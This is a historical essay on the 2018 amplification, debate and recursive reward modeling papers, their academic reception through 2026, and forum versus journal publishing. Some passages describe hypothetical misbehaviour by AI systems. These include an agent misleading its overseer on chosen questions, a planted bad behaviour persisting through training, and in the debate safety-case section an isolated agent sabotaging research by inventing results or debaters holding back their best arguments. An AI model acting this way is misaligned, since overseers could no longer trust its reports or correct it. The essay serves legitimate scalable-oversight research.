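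Distillation could lose alignment in a way that accuracy would not reveal. An agent that makes random mistakes can get the same score as one that misleads its overseer on a few chosen questions. The debate experiment could not detect this because its agents did not learn, and the reward modeling paper's results concerned single agents.

Even then, researchers might have been able to plant a rare bad behavior in an early agent, run several rounds of training, and check whether the behavior faded, persisted or spread. This would have revealed little about agents with goals of their own, but it would have been a first measurement of how faithfully each round preserves the properties of the previous agent, which the argument by induction takes for granted.

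### A narrower claim or a missing argument

A generous reading is that the researchers limited their claims to what they could show. Their statements of purpose support this reading. OpenAI described amplification as "in its very early stages" and said it was publishing anyway because the idea might prove to be a scalable approach to safety. Irving and colleagues announced "preliminary proof-of-concept experiments". In the debate paper, they warn that training could be unsafe even if the agents end up aligned, and that other methods will have to deal with unusual inputs and safe exploration. Leike and colleagues caution against treating their proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Some of the missing ideas were also too vague for a technical paper, since even Christiano and Dai had misunderstood each other about corrigibility.

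A harsher reading is that the papers left out the part the safety argument depends on. The best evidence is Zhu's warning, in an FAQ published a few months before the October paper, that describing Christiano's agenda as repeated imitation "omits critical components of his agenda that ensure alignment". Christiano and colleagues still tested repeated imitation. They listed it among their simplifications but didn't tell readers that reinforcement learning was supposed to provide most of the assurance of alignment.

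Shah's opinion in the Alignment Newsletter fits both readings. He called the October paper his new favourite explanation of how iterated amplification works and recommended reading it in full, but noted that it "does not explain a lot of Paul's thinking".

The generous reading seems right for the debate and reward modeling papers, which discuss at length what they have not solved. The harsher one fits the October paper better. That paper is clear and careful about how to obtain a training signal, and it claims only the limited safety benefit of relying less on flawed proxies. But OpenAI announced the method as "an AI safety technique", and neither the announcement nor the paper explains what else would have to work before the technique was safe. The missing ideas were vague, which partly excuses the omission, but Leike and colleagues needed just one paragraph to explain that errors might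 build up from agent to agent and that their argument for alignment depended on preventing this.

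## How academic machine learning received the three papers, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 papers turned ideas from blog posts into proposals that machine learning researchers could test, but for several years few researchers tested them. Interest grew, mostly in debate, once language models could write coherent arguments.

### Three preprints

None of the three papers seems to have appeared in a journal or at a peer-reviewed conference. In slides for ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, still cited "AI safety via debate" as an arXiv preprint, and Irving would have known about any later version. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the reward modeling paper by Leike and colleagues under CoRR, its label for arXiv. Leike's own website names the conferences that published the 2017 preference paper and two later ones, but gives only a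 year for the reward modeling paper. The amplification paper probably also remained a preprint, though the evidence is weaker.

No reviews of the papers seem to be public, so it is unclear whether conferences rejected them or the authors never submitted them. The November paper on recursive reward modeling set out a research agenda built around existing experiments, which would have been an awkward fit for most machine learning conferences and may explain why it didn't appear at one. That explanation doesn't apply to the amplification paper, which had an algorithm, five tasks and a comparison with supervised learning.

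What later researchers did with the three papers is better evidence of their reception than citation counts. Riedel and Deibel collected counts from Google Scholar for a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which aims to be nearly complete for papers that safety organisations produced between 2016 and 2020. They warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that this is a poor guide to its importance. Their data also lack citation dates, so a paper ignored for years would look the same as one that was popular from the start. A total also counts researchers who build on debate the same as those who mention it once under related work.

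### Oxford and Toronto, 2019

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, were among the first to study debate mathematically. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, they noted that theoretical work on debate had "mostly been neglected". They defined the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and called a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always gives zero error.

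Their simplest model concerns questions whose answer is a number between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all the facts. They give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one fact each, and the judge ends up with an estimate f. The first debater's payoff is

u₁ = |f − a₂| − |f − a₁|,

and the second debater's is the negative of this. If the judge ends at 0.7 and the answers were 0.8 and 0.4, the first debater gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Each debater therefore does best by predicting what the judge will believe, which may not be the truth.

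Suppose someone has tossed three fair coins, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd (1) or even (0). If each debater can reveal only one coin, the judge sees two of the three and still considers odd and even equally likely. Both debaters should answer 0.5, although both know the right answer is 0 or 1. With three turns each, either could reveal every coin. Kovařík and Carey also proved that speaking second is never a disadvantage in this game, which agrees with the results on handwritten digits.

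This was academic work, but it came from an institute that already studied AI safety and had hosted some of the discussions behind the debate paper. A machine learning seminar at the University of Toronto is a better sign of outside interest. Malyska and Unger taught the amplification paper there on 27 November 2019 (*Meta-reasoning CSC2547 Presentation*, 2019). They compared its method to *The Karate Kid*, in which a student practises simple moves and later finds that they add up to karate.

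They called the paper a "huge step forward in a relatively new field" and praised it for giving people a place in the training process. They also listed its limitations:

- It introduces a very general framework but implements only a simplified version.
- The code was not available, and the description was not detailed enough for anyone to reproduce the work easily.
- The agent always starts as a blank slate.
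- The method assumes that tasks break down in a meaningful way into questions that the agent trains on.

Dai and Yudkowsky had argued the last point at much greater length. The complaint about missing code is more practical and matters most to someone who wants to run the method. Starting from a blank slate also turned out to be important, because later researchers would start from pretrained models.

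Malyska and Unger also covered the reward modeling paper, and described its approach as "more or less" iterated amplification with a reward model in place of supervised learning. Dai had suspected much the same a year earlier. They gave debate one line, on the last slide. This is weak evidence, from a single class, that debate was not certain to become the most popular of the three.

The alignment community later also used the amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues for teaching. The AI Safety Fundamentals courses include it among their resources, and their podcast has an audio version.

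### Waiting for language models

The obvious reason for the delay is that the proposals needed language models that did not exist in 2018. Christiano and colleagues trained a slightly modified Transformer, the kind of network behind the language models that followed, but it began with random answers and learned only its five tasks. It could not have helped a person compare two transit systems, because it had not been trained on any text about transit.

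A model already trained on large amounts of text can give a person some useful help from the first round. This prior training matters even more for debate, because an agent that can't write a sensible paragraph can't expose the flaw in someone else's, and self-play between two such agents would give a judge little basis for choosing a winner. OpenAI's researchers therefore used human debaters in 2019.

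In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied amplification's central idea to ordinary text. They trained a language model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. People could judge much of its work without having read the book, which is close to what Leike and colleagues had imagined for an agent that writes novels.

At DeepMind, Irving worked towards debate in stages. In July 2022 he told Filan about three projects, none of which was itself a debate. One used language models to find flaws in language models, another trained a model to support its claims with citations, and the third studied how uncertain a model should be about the quality of different answers. The projects were relevant to debate because a debater needs to be able to attack an answer and show the judge evidence, and the judge needs some idea of how far to trust each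 side.

The lack of language models can't be the whole explanation, because proving theorems doesn't require them. Many others could have worked on the theory in 2019, as Kovařík and Carey did. Barnes and Christiano extended it in 2020, but the first protocol designed for debaters with limited computing power didn't appear until 2023. A shortage of researchers probably slowed the theoretical work. Riedel and Deibel found 92 papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020 across all of technical AI safety, although they covered organisations without a safety focus less thoroughly. Capable models later gave more people a reason to work on the subject.

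### Debate reaches the conferences

By 2023 debate was the main plan for scalable oversight at Anthropic. Bowman (2023) presented it at an alignment workshop under the heading "Human-Moderated AI-AI Debate". The aim was to get language models to give correct answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. On his slide he credited the 2018 debate paper and later work by Irving and Amanda Askell, Barnes, and Hubinger. In the talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he called the plan a "fork" of those older ideas. He hoped that each answer people relied on would ultimately rest on something a person had fully understood, so that nobody had to defer much to the model.

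Peer-reviewed work followed in 2024:

- ICML published the theory of doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.
- Khan and colleagues won a best paper award at the same conference for their experiments with persuasive language models, as Julian Michael recalled in *Empirical Progress on Debate*.
- NeurIPS accepted the study of weak judges by Kenton and colleagues for its main track.

The original preprint seems never to have passed peer review, but six years later referees had approved both a theoretical and an experimental extension of its idea.

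The same ICML also published the harshest academic criticism of the 2018 papers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) divided most earlier alignment research into two groups. The first, which included all three 2018 papers, addressed the problem of supervising superhuman systems but remained "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". The second, which included the work on summarising books, experimented with people supervising current models but did not deal with the difficulties that superhuman ones may bring. Leike, who led one of the 2018 papers, was a co-author.

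Their alternative was to let a small model play the human. They trained it on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To see how much of the larger model's ability survived the poor supervision, they measured the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is how well the large model does when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student gets 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

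On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. But models trained by weaker supervisors usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This was the weakest result, and the task was reward modeling, on which Leike and colleagues had built their proposal. The result supports the 2018 argument that people need help with judging, because a reward model does not reliably make up for a weak judge.

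Amplification and debate try to strengthen the supervisor, whereas weak-to-strong generalization relies on the student knowing more than its supervisor. The two approaches overlap in one experiment, where Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping. They call it a long-standing idea in alignment and credit it partly to Christiano. A small model labeled chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labeled them for the next, and this worked better than having the small model supervise the largest one directly. The chain resembles the one in Christiano's 2014 posts, except that it never has several copies of a model work together.

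Their verdict was fair to the 2018 papers. Christiano and colleagues had called their own tasks toy problems, and the reward modeling paper did not test the recursion. But the verdict was already out of date for debate, since by the time of the conference people and language models had been debating real stories for a year or more.

### A safety case built on debate

Government researchers took up debate as well. In May 2025, four at the UK's AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account so far of how a developer might rely on debate. A safety case, a format borrowed from safety engineering, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Earlier sketches for advanced AI were mostly based on the system being too weak to do serious harm, or on its developers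 being able to contain it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue that the system would not try to cause such harm, and their central evidence is a theory of training instead of test results.

The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. One copy of the agent answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might spend 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two, then send back a document like a research paper. The developers reset the data centre afterwards. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

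A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. Near an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim is the reason for the isolated data centre. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the delay before the next round of training, and T the number of decisions. If the training signal is perfect, the system's total loss compared with an aligned one grows no faster than

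ρk√T.

With ρ = 1 and k = 10, and ignoring a constant factor, the formula allows a loss of 1,000 over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over a million. The average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01 because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. If a single decision could cause a loss of a million, the formula would give no useful assurance.

Part of the first claim is that neither debater has been holding back its best arguments. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob for longer. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that she had explored properly. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and expect to need new methods for looking inside the network. They say nobody can currently make a strong argument for alignment from the sketch.

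The sketch also excludes questions that involve a value judgement, such as which of two transit systems to choose. Anthropic's plan was limited to factual questions too. These institutions therefore adopted a narrower version of debate than the original proposal, which let people ask about actions as well as facts.

Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, followed the sketch with forum posts on prover-estimator debate and on relativisation in June 2025. In August he announced the institute's Alignment Project, which lists cognitive science among its research areas. He has since launched Resolution, a research organisation first named Sequent. Irving describes its work as a portfolio of safety bets, so its $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving does not reflect support for debate alone.

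Holland and colleagues, all at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied what a debate can reveal besides its verdict. None of them had worked on the earlier debate papers, but they took the protocol seriously enough to look for a weakness and propose a repair.

### Citation and use

These later works treat the three papers very differently:

| Later work | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
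|---|---|---|---|
| Malyska and Unger, 2019 | One line of comparison | Main subject | Discussed as related work |
| Bowman, 2023 | Basis of the plan | Not credited | Not credited |
| Burns and colleagues, 2024 | Cited as earlier work | Cited as earlier work | Cited as earlier work |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | Basis of the safety case | Named as an alternative | Named as an alternative |
| Holland and colleagues, 2026 | Extend a later protocol | Named as another approach | Named as another approach |

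A citation index would give each 2018 paper the same credit for the last two rows, although only debate does any work in them.

Use in training is a stricter test. Companies train their assistants with reward models, and Burns and colleagues call learning from human feedback a core part of the process, but that practice comes from the 2017 preference paper, whose method is not recursive. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment shows that debate training can run on a modern model, but the method is still some way from being a normal part of how companies build their products.

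Debate did much better than the other two. Formal publication can't explain this if all three remained preprints, and the strength of the original experiments can't either, since amplification's were more thorough. OpenAI released its debate game as a website on the day it announced the paper, while amplification had no public code. That may have helped debate a little, but researchers who wanted to use language models would have had to write new code anyway.

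Debate is easier to test than amplification or recursive reward modeling. A researcher needs a question with a known answer, two copies of a language model and a judge who hasn't seen the evidence, and can then compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate. No training is necessary. Testing amplification properly requires splitting up real questions, training a model on the results and repeating this for several rounds. Recursive reward modeling needs trained helpers before the main agent can start. This difference probably mattered most, because debate experiments multiplied as soon as models could play both sides.

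Debate also had a theorem with explicit assumptions that complexity theorists could try to weaken, whereas the argument for amplification depended on notions like corrigibility that nobody had defined.

The authors' careers also explain part of the difference. Irving kept working on debate at DeepMind and then in government, and he co-wrote much of the later theory. Christiano turned to other training methods. Leike moved to OpenAI, where he helped develop ChatGPT, and later to Anthropic. But Irving did not run the experiments at New York University or write the Australian paper, so his persistence can't account for all of the interest in debate.

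Amplification and recursive reward modeling may also have had more influence than the use of their names suggests. The book summaries of 2021 are one example. Leike's publications include "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" (2024), about models that help people check code written by another model, which is the kind of help the reward modeling paper proposed. He still describes his research as looking for ways to train AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. Researchers who use only one part of a framework have little reason to keep its name, while those who have two models argue before a judge will probably call it debate.

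## What blog-based research gained and lost

Christiano worked on amplification in public for nearly four years before he and his colleagues posted a paper about it. His blog and its comment threads brought him criticism while he could still change the design, but they also left people who wanted to use his work unsure what he was proposing. Several of them wrote guides to the proposal, and these guides are the best evidence of what was unclear.

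### Criticism that came early

Christiano's critics saw his research at every stage, whereas referees usually see only finished work. He gave up on ensembles because of Taylor's argument about dishonest predictors, and he lowered his overall goals because of an objection to security amplification, apparently from Dai. Both changes came before October 2018, so he had no published results to defend.

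The criticism also came quickly and in the open. Yudkowsky's long critique appeared online, with Christiano's replies, nine weeks after Yudkowsky wrote it. A former neuroscientist, commenting on David Krueger's LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" and pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public. Anyone can still read the argument between Dai and Christiano and judge who argued better, which is rarely possible with referees' reports.

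Posts also let people argue about questions that no experiment could yet test, such as whether corrigibility could last through a hundred rounds of training. Some of these arguments led nowhere, and the broad kind of corrigibility still has no precise definition. Others were productive. Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in a forum post, even though it undercut Christiano's own earlier work, and later formal papers tried to solve it. Conference reviewers might have been less interested in a report that a method had stopped working.

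The threads were fairly open to people without academic posts. Dai, probably Christiano's most effective critic, belonged to none of the institutions involved. Chi Nguyen, who had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety, received detailed comments from Christiano on a guide to his work. But Nguyen wrote it during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a newcomer without such a connection might have found it harder to get Christiano's attention.

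### Guides to one person's ideas

In early 2018, Ajeya Cotra explained the basic loop in a summary that Christiano included in his sequence. Nguyen later found the summary easy to understand but short on detail.

Alex Zhu explained the details of Christiano's agenda in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, after being "very confused" and asking Christiano for clarification many times. Christiano had Zhu correct serious errors in early drafts before he endorsed the result. Zhu warned that readers often misunderstood how HCH relates to the agents that training produces. In Zhu's account, readers should picture AI assistants in the tree instead of people, and no trained agent ever has to think the way the tree does. Even with Christiano's help, Zhu remained confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of an agent's thinking. Zhu also thought people often mistook Christiano's optimism about his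 agenda for a claim to have solved alignment.

The FAQ did help at least one reader, who later wrote that it was the first text that made the whole agenda clear to them and a major reason they came to work on it.

In April 2018, Vaniver, a LessWrong writer, posted a list of confusions, mostly about approval-directed agents. Vaniver had taken Christiano's argument to be that a chain of small aligned pieces makes a large aligned system, a reading Christiano rejected that spring in his replies to Yudkowsky. Looking back in 2019, Vaniver described the confusions as "correct objections to the thing I was hallucinating Paul meant". By then Vaniver understood the hope to be that each piece has an incentive to answer honestly, and that the pieces exchange plain English messages people can inspect. Vaniver credited a conversation with someone called Evan for turning some of the remaining confusion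 into clear disagreement, and told readers not to take the post as Christiano's view.

One of those disagreements is a good objection. Training the system to split questions well involves asking it whether a particular split was good. Someone can check an estimate of how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737 against the true number, but it is much harder to find out which way of thinking produces the best estimates, so the system may simply rate its usual splits as good. Vaniver had first objected to something Christiano had not meant, and took more than a year to reach an objection to what he did mean.

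Nguyen's guide, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), was the most ambitious of these texts. Nguyen thought that no existing account was both easy and complete, and found Christiano's own sequence quite difficult. Christiano reviewed the first third to a half of the draft, and Nguyen pasted his comments into it word for word. Several of them correct basic points:

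| What Nguyen wrote | What Christiano answered |
|---|---|
| The scheme should prevent catastrophic mistakes | It should prevent only intentional catastrophic actions |
| It is a safe version of self-play | It has to compete with deep learning in general |
| The rounds might take seconds or millennia | They run alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long |
| Full success would be one AI system that improves itself as far as possible | People would probably train many narrower systems |
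| A corrigible agent is also trying to do what its user wants | Not really true, "though I may well have said it" |

Blogging was only partly to blame for these misunderstandings. OpenAI's two 2018 papers also used AlphaZero as a model, so it was reasonable to associate amplification with self-play. The October paper was clearer than the blog posts about timing. The posts describe separate rounds, while the paper makes it clear that one round can start before the previous one finishes. Yet Nguyen, a careful newcomer, listed the posts, a video and a podcast among the main resources, but not the paper.

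The last row shows how a statement can stay online after its author changes his mind. Nguyen relied on a view Christiano had expressed in April 2018. A journal article can go out of date too, but readers expect it to represent what its author thought on one date. Christiano's posts were closer to a conversation, and readers had to work out which parts he still believed.

They could settle this only by asking him. He was generous with his time, but it was limited. He never got to the second half of Nguyen's guide, so it has no corrections from him, and given how much he changed in the first half, it probably contains mistakes that readers can't identify. The guides also didn't end the confusion. The pages that link to Zhu's FAQ include a question from September 2019 about how all the iterative and recursive approaches differ, a list of "resolved confusions" from that autumn, and another guide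 from November 2020, two years after the paper.

Nguyen's guide also shows the benefit of a low bar for publication. It sat unfinished for a year before Nguyen posted it as it was. Under a journal's standards it might never have appeared, and Christiano's corrections would have stayed in a private document.

### How much of the field was on the forum

Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They found more theory on the forum, more applied work on arXiv, and rapid growth in both. They also concluded that sharing ideas across many media for speed had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter, which matches what Zhu, Vaniver and Nguyen experienced.

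A forum post can be a few paragraphs long, so three posts for every paper does not mean three times as much research. Papers were also hard to count. In the forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the researchers say they were surprised by an apparent fall in arXiv papers in recent years. The fall turned out to be spurious, and they corrected the published dataset. They also found that a small number of people wrote a great deal, with six researchers having more than 60 articles each.

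*Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. To show the size of AI research as a whole, the post also cites the 15,920 different authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2019. The Alignment Forum had far fewer members, so a result that appeared only there could easily reach most alignment researchers but almost no machine learning researchers.

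Krueger had already tried to reach machine learning researchers. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They attributed this partly to the habit of explaining safety work through smaller and more concrete problems, as the three 2018 papers had done. People had thought a great deal about the risk, but much of that thinking was informal or non-technical. Their report set out 29 research directions for AI researchers with some interest in the subject who wanted somewhere to start.

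Later histories of the field show the same gap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from June 2016, with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. By June 2016, Christiano had been posting his proposals for a year and a half. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a close reading of influential alignment papers that began with four "seed papers", each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. One is the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and the other three, from 2021 and 2022, are about training language model assistants. This selection method was very unlikely to pick a blog post, so historians who use it can miss the posts even if they were influential.

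### Experiments and credit

Researchers could publish an idea on a blog without having a result. In 2014, Christiano proposed that overseers use an agent's help, but he and his colleagues did not publish a test of amplification with neural networks until 2018. During that time, he and Yudkowsky never chose the simple test task that Christiano had hoped would settle part of their dispute. To submit a conference paper, at least one of them would have had to choose a task.

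But the lack of experiments had other causes, especially the weakness of language models at the time. Ought and the researchers who tested debate on people both reported their work online, so blog posts did not prevent experiments. The posts' main effect was probably to let an argument continue for years without anyone having to test it.

One participant in the discussion of Krueger's post warned that researchers who publish only on LessWrong risk having their ideas stolen and will certainly get fewer citations. Nobody stole Christiano's ideas, but DeepMind's researchers credited amplification to the October paper rather than to his posts. He didn't seem to mind, though he had a job at OpenAI and was well known. A young researcher whose posts went uncited would have had more to lose.

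### The argument over journals and conferences

Krueger, who had also co-written DeepMind's reward modeling paper, wanted alignment researchers to make their work readable and publishable in academic fields. He added, cynically, that keeping research out of academic venues protects the position of the people already doing it, because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to them and more skilled competitors stay away.

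Commenters disputed this. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the forum, while many journals charge for access. Another suggested a simpler explanation, that people exaggerate the downsides of academic writing because they find it boring and frustrating. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. The history of amplification supports him on that narrower point. Christiano answered nearly everyone, which suggests he wasn't trying to protect an advantage, but people who wanted to understand his agenda still had to go to him.

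The main objection in the thread concerned time. An alignment researcher who works on neuroscience had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, and was sure this was the right decision. The researcher argued that getting results into machine learning conferences would cut some people's useful research by half or more, especially if it influenced which problems they chose. Journal publication also doesn't guarantee readers. The researcher often read neuroscience papers closely and contacted their authors, who sometimes said that nobody else had read the paper that closely apart from their collaborators and the referees.

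A commenter who wrote for both kinds of venue replied that this was the wrong calculation, because the burden of publishing falls on the author while most of the benefit goes to other people. Authors who consider only themselves will therefore publish too little. The commenter said that writing for referees had made their own thinking clearer, and warned that it is easy to believe you are making progress on a forum when a referee would quickly see that the work repeats something you haven't read. An outside reader gave an example from LessWrong, where people were applying the study of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had thought of it.

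Several people favoured arXiv as a compromise but disagreed about how easy it was to use. One had the impression that its moderators did not want forum posts. Another said the moderators had accepted submissions from the alignment community despite fairly rough formatting. A third, who had helped turn two forum projects into preprints, found the effort worthwhile but said both needed a lot of rewriting.

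The 2018 debate paper is good evidence for this compromise, since other researchers built on it even though it seems to have remained a preprint. They needed a text that stated the rules of the game and proved a theorem under explicit assumptions. A referee might have improved the paper, but its main advantage over the author's earlier posts was that readers could understand it without them.

Writers can also be clearer without changing venue. NicholasKross (2023), in *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, argued that alignment researchers have no shared basic assumptions, unlike biologists, who can refer newcomers to a textbook, and so have to spell out every step, define their terms and link to whatever they take for granted. The post links to Zhu's FAQ, which was still a standard guide to Christiano's ideas five years after it appeared.

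The replies on LessWrong were mostly about the effort of writing clearly. One reader thought it was often reasonable to write only for people who already accept the same premises, even if others struggle to follow. NicholasKross agreed that clarity matters less inside small groups and added a note to the post saying so. This may have conceded too much, because even two people can overestimate how much understanding they share. Dai and Christiano had discussed the same scheme for about two years and still meant different things by "corrigible".

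Other readers objected to the advice itself. One argued that outsiders rarely read long texts carefully, so a writer who wants to reach them should usually say less. A teacher of first-year college students called the post one of the clearer things on LessWrong but "still a slog", then rewrote a passage in plainer words. A reader of the EA Forum copy complained that people in the community had grown complacent and forgotten to adjust their language for outsiders.

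Formal publication does not solve the problem of vague terms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), an analysis of 172 papers on value alignment, found their terminology inconsistent and imprecise, and said this made the state of the field hard to assess. A conference may also assign a paper to a referee who understands "alignment" differently from its author. For example, a paper on deceptive agents could go to a referee who studies how to make chatbots polite. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that major venues create separate submission tracks for different kinds of alignment research and choose reviewers to match.

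### Posts and papers by 2026

The two literatures have become less separate since 2018, when only one of the three papers cited any of Christiano's posts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites Christiano's 2020 post "Learning the prior", a 2019 post on gradient hacking, and a shortform entry, the forum's format for brief notes, alongside DeepMind's 2018 paper and the study of weak-to-strong generalization. Holland and colleagues also cite Irving and Marshall's Alignment Forum post on relativisation alongside papers from leading conferences.

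Readers of these papers can now trace an idea back to where someone first argued for it, which readers of the October 2018 paper could not do. But authors can change a post after it has been cited. NicholasKross marked and dated the additions to "No, You Need to Write Clearer", but authors don't have to do this. arXiv, by contrast, keeps every version of a paper, so readers can check what a citation referred to.

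*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also cites the research blogs of Anthropic and of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Institutional blogs let researchers publish as quickly as Christiano did, and newcomers are more likely to find them than one person's Medium page. But the organisation that did the research also decides what to publish, so readers still depend on outside critics to find mistakes.

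Some researchers now publish the same work as both a paper and a forum post, as Elasky and colleagues did with their study of weak judges. A reader of the forum post persuaded them that the study's format was not really adversarial.
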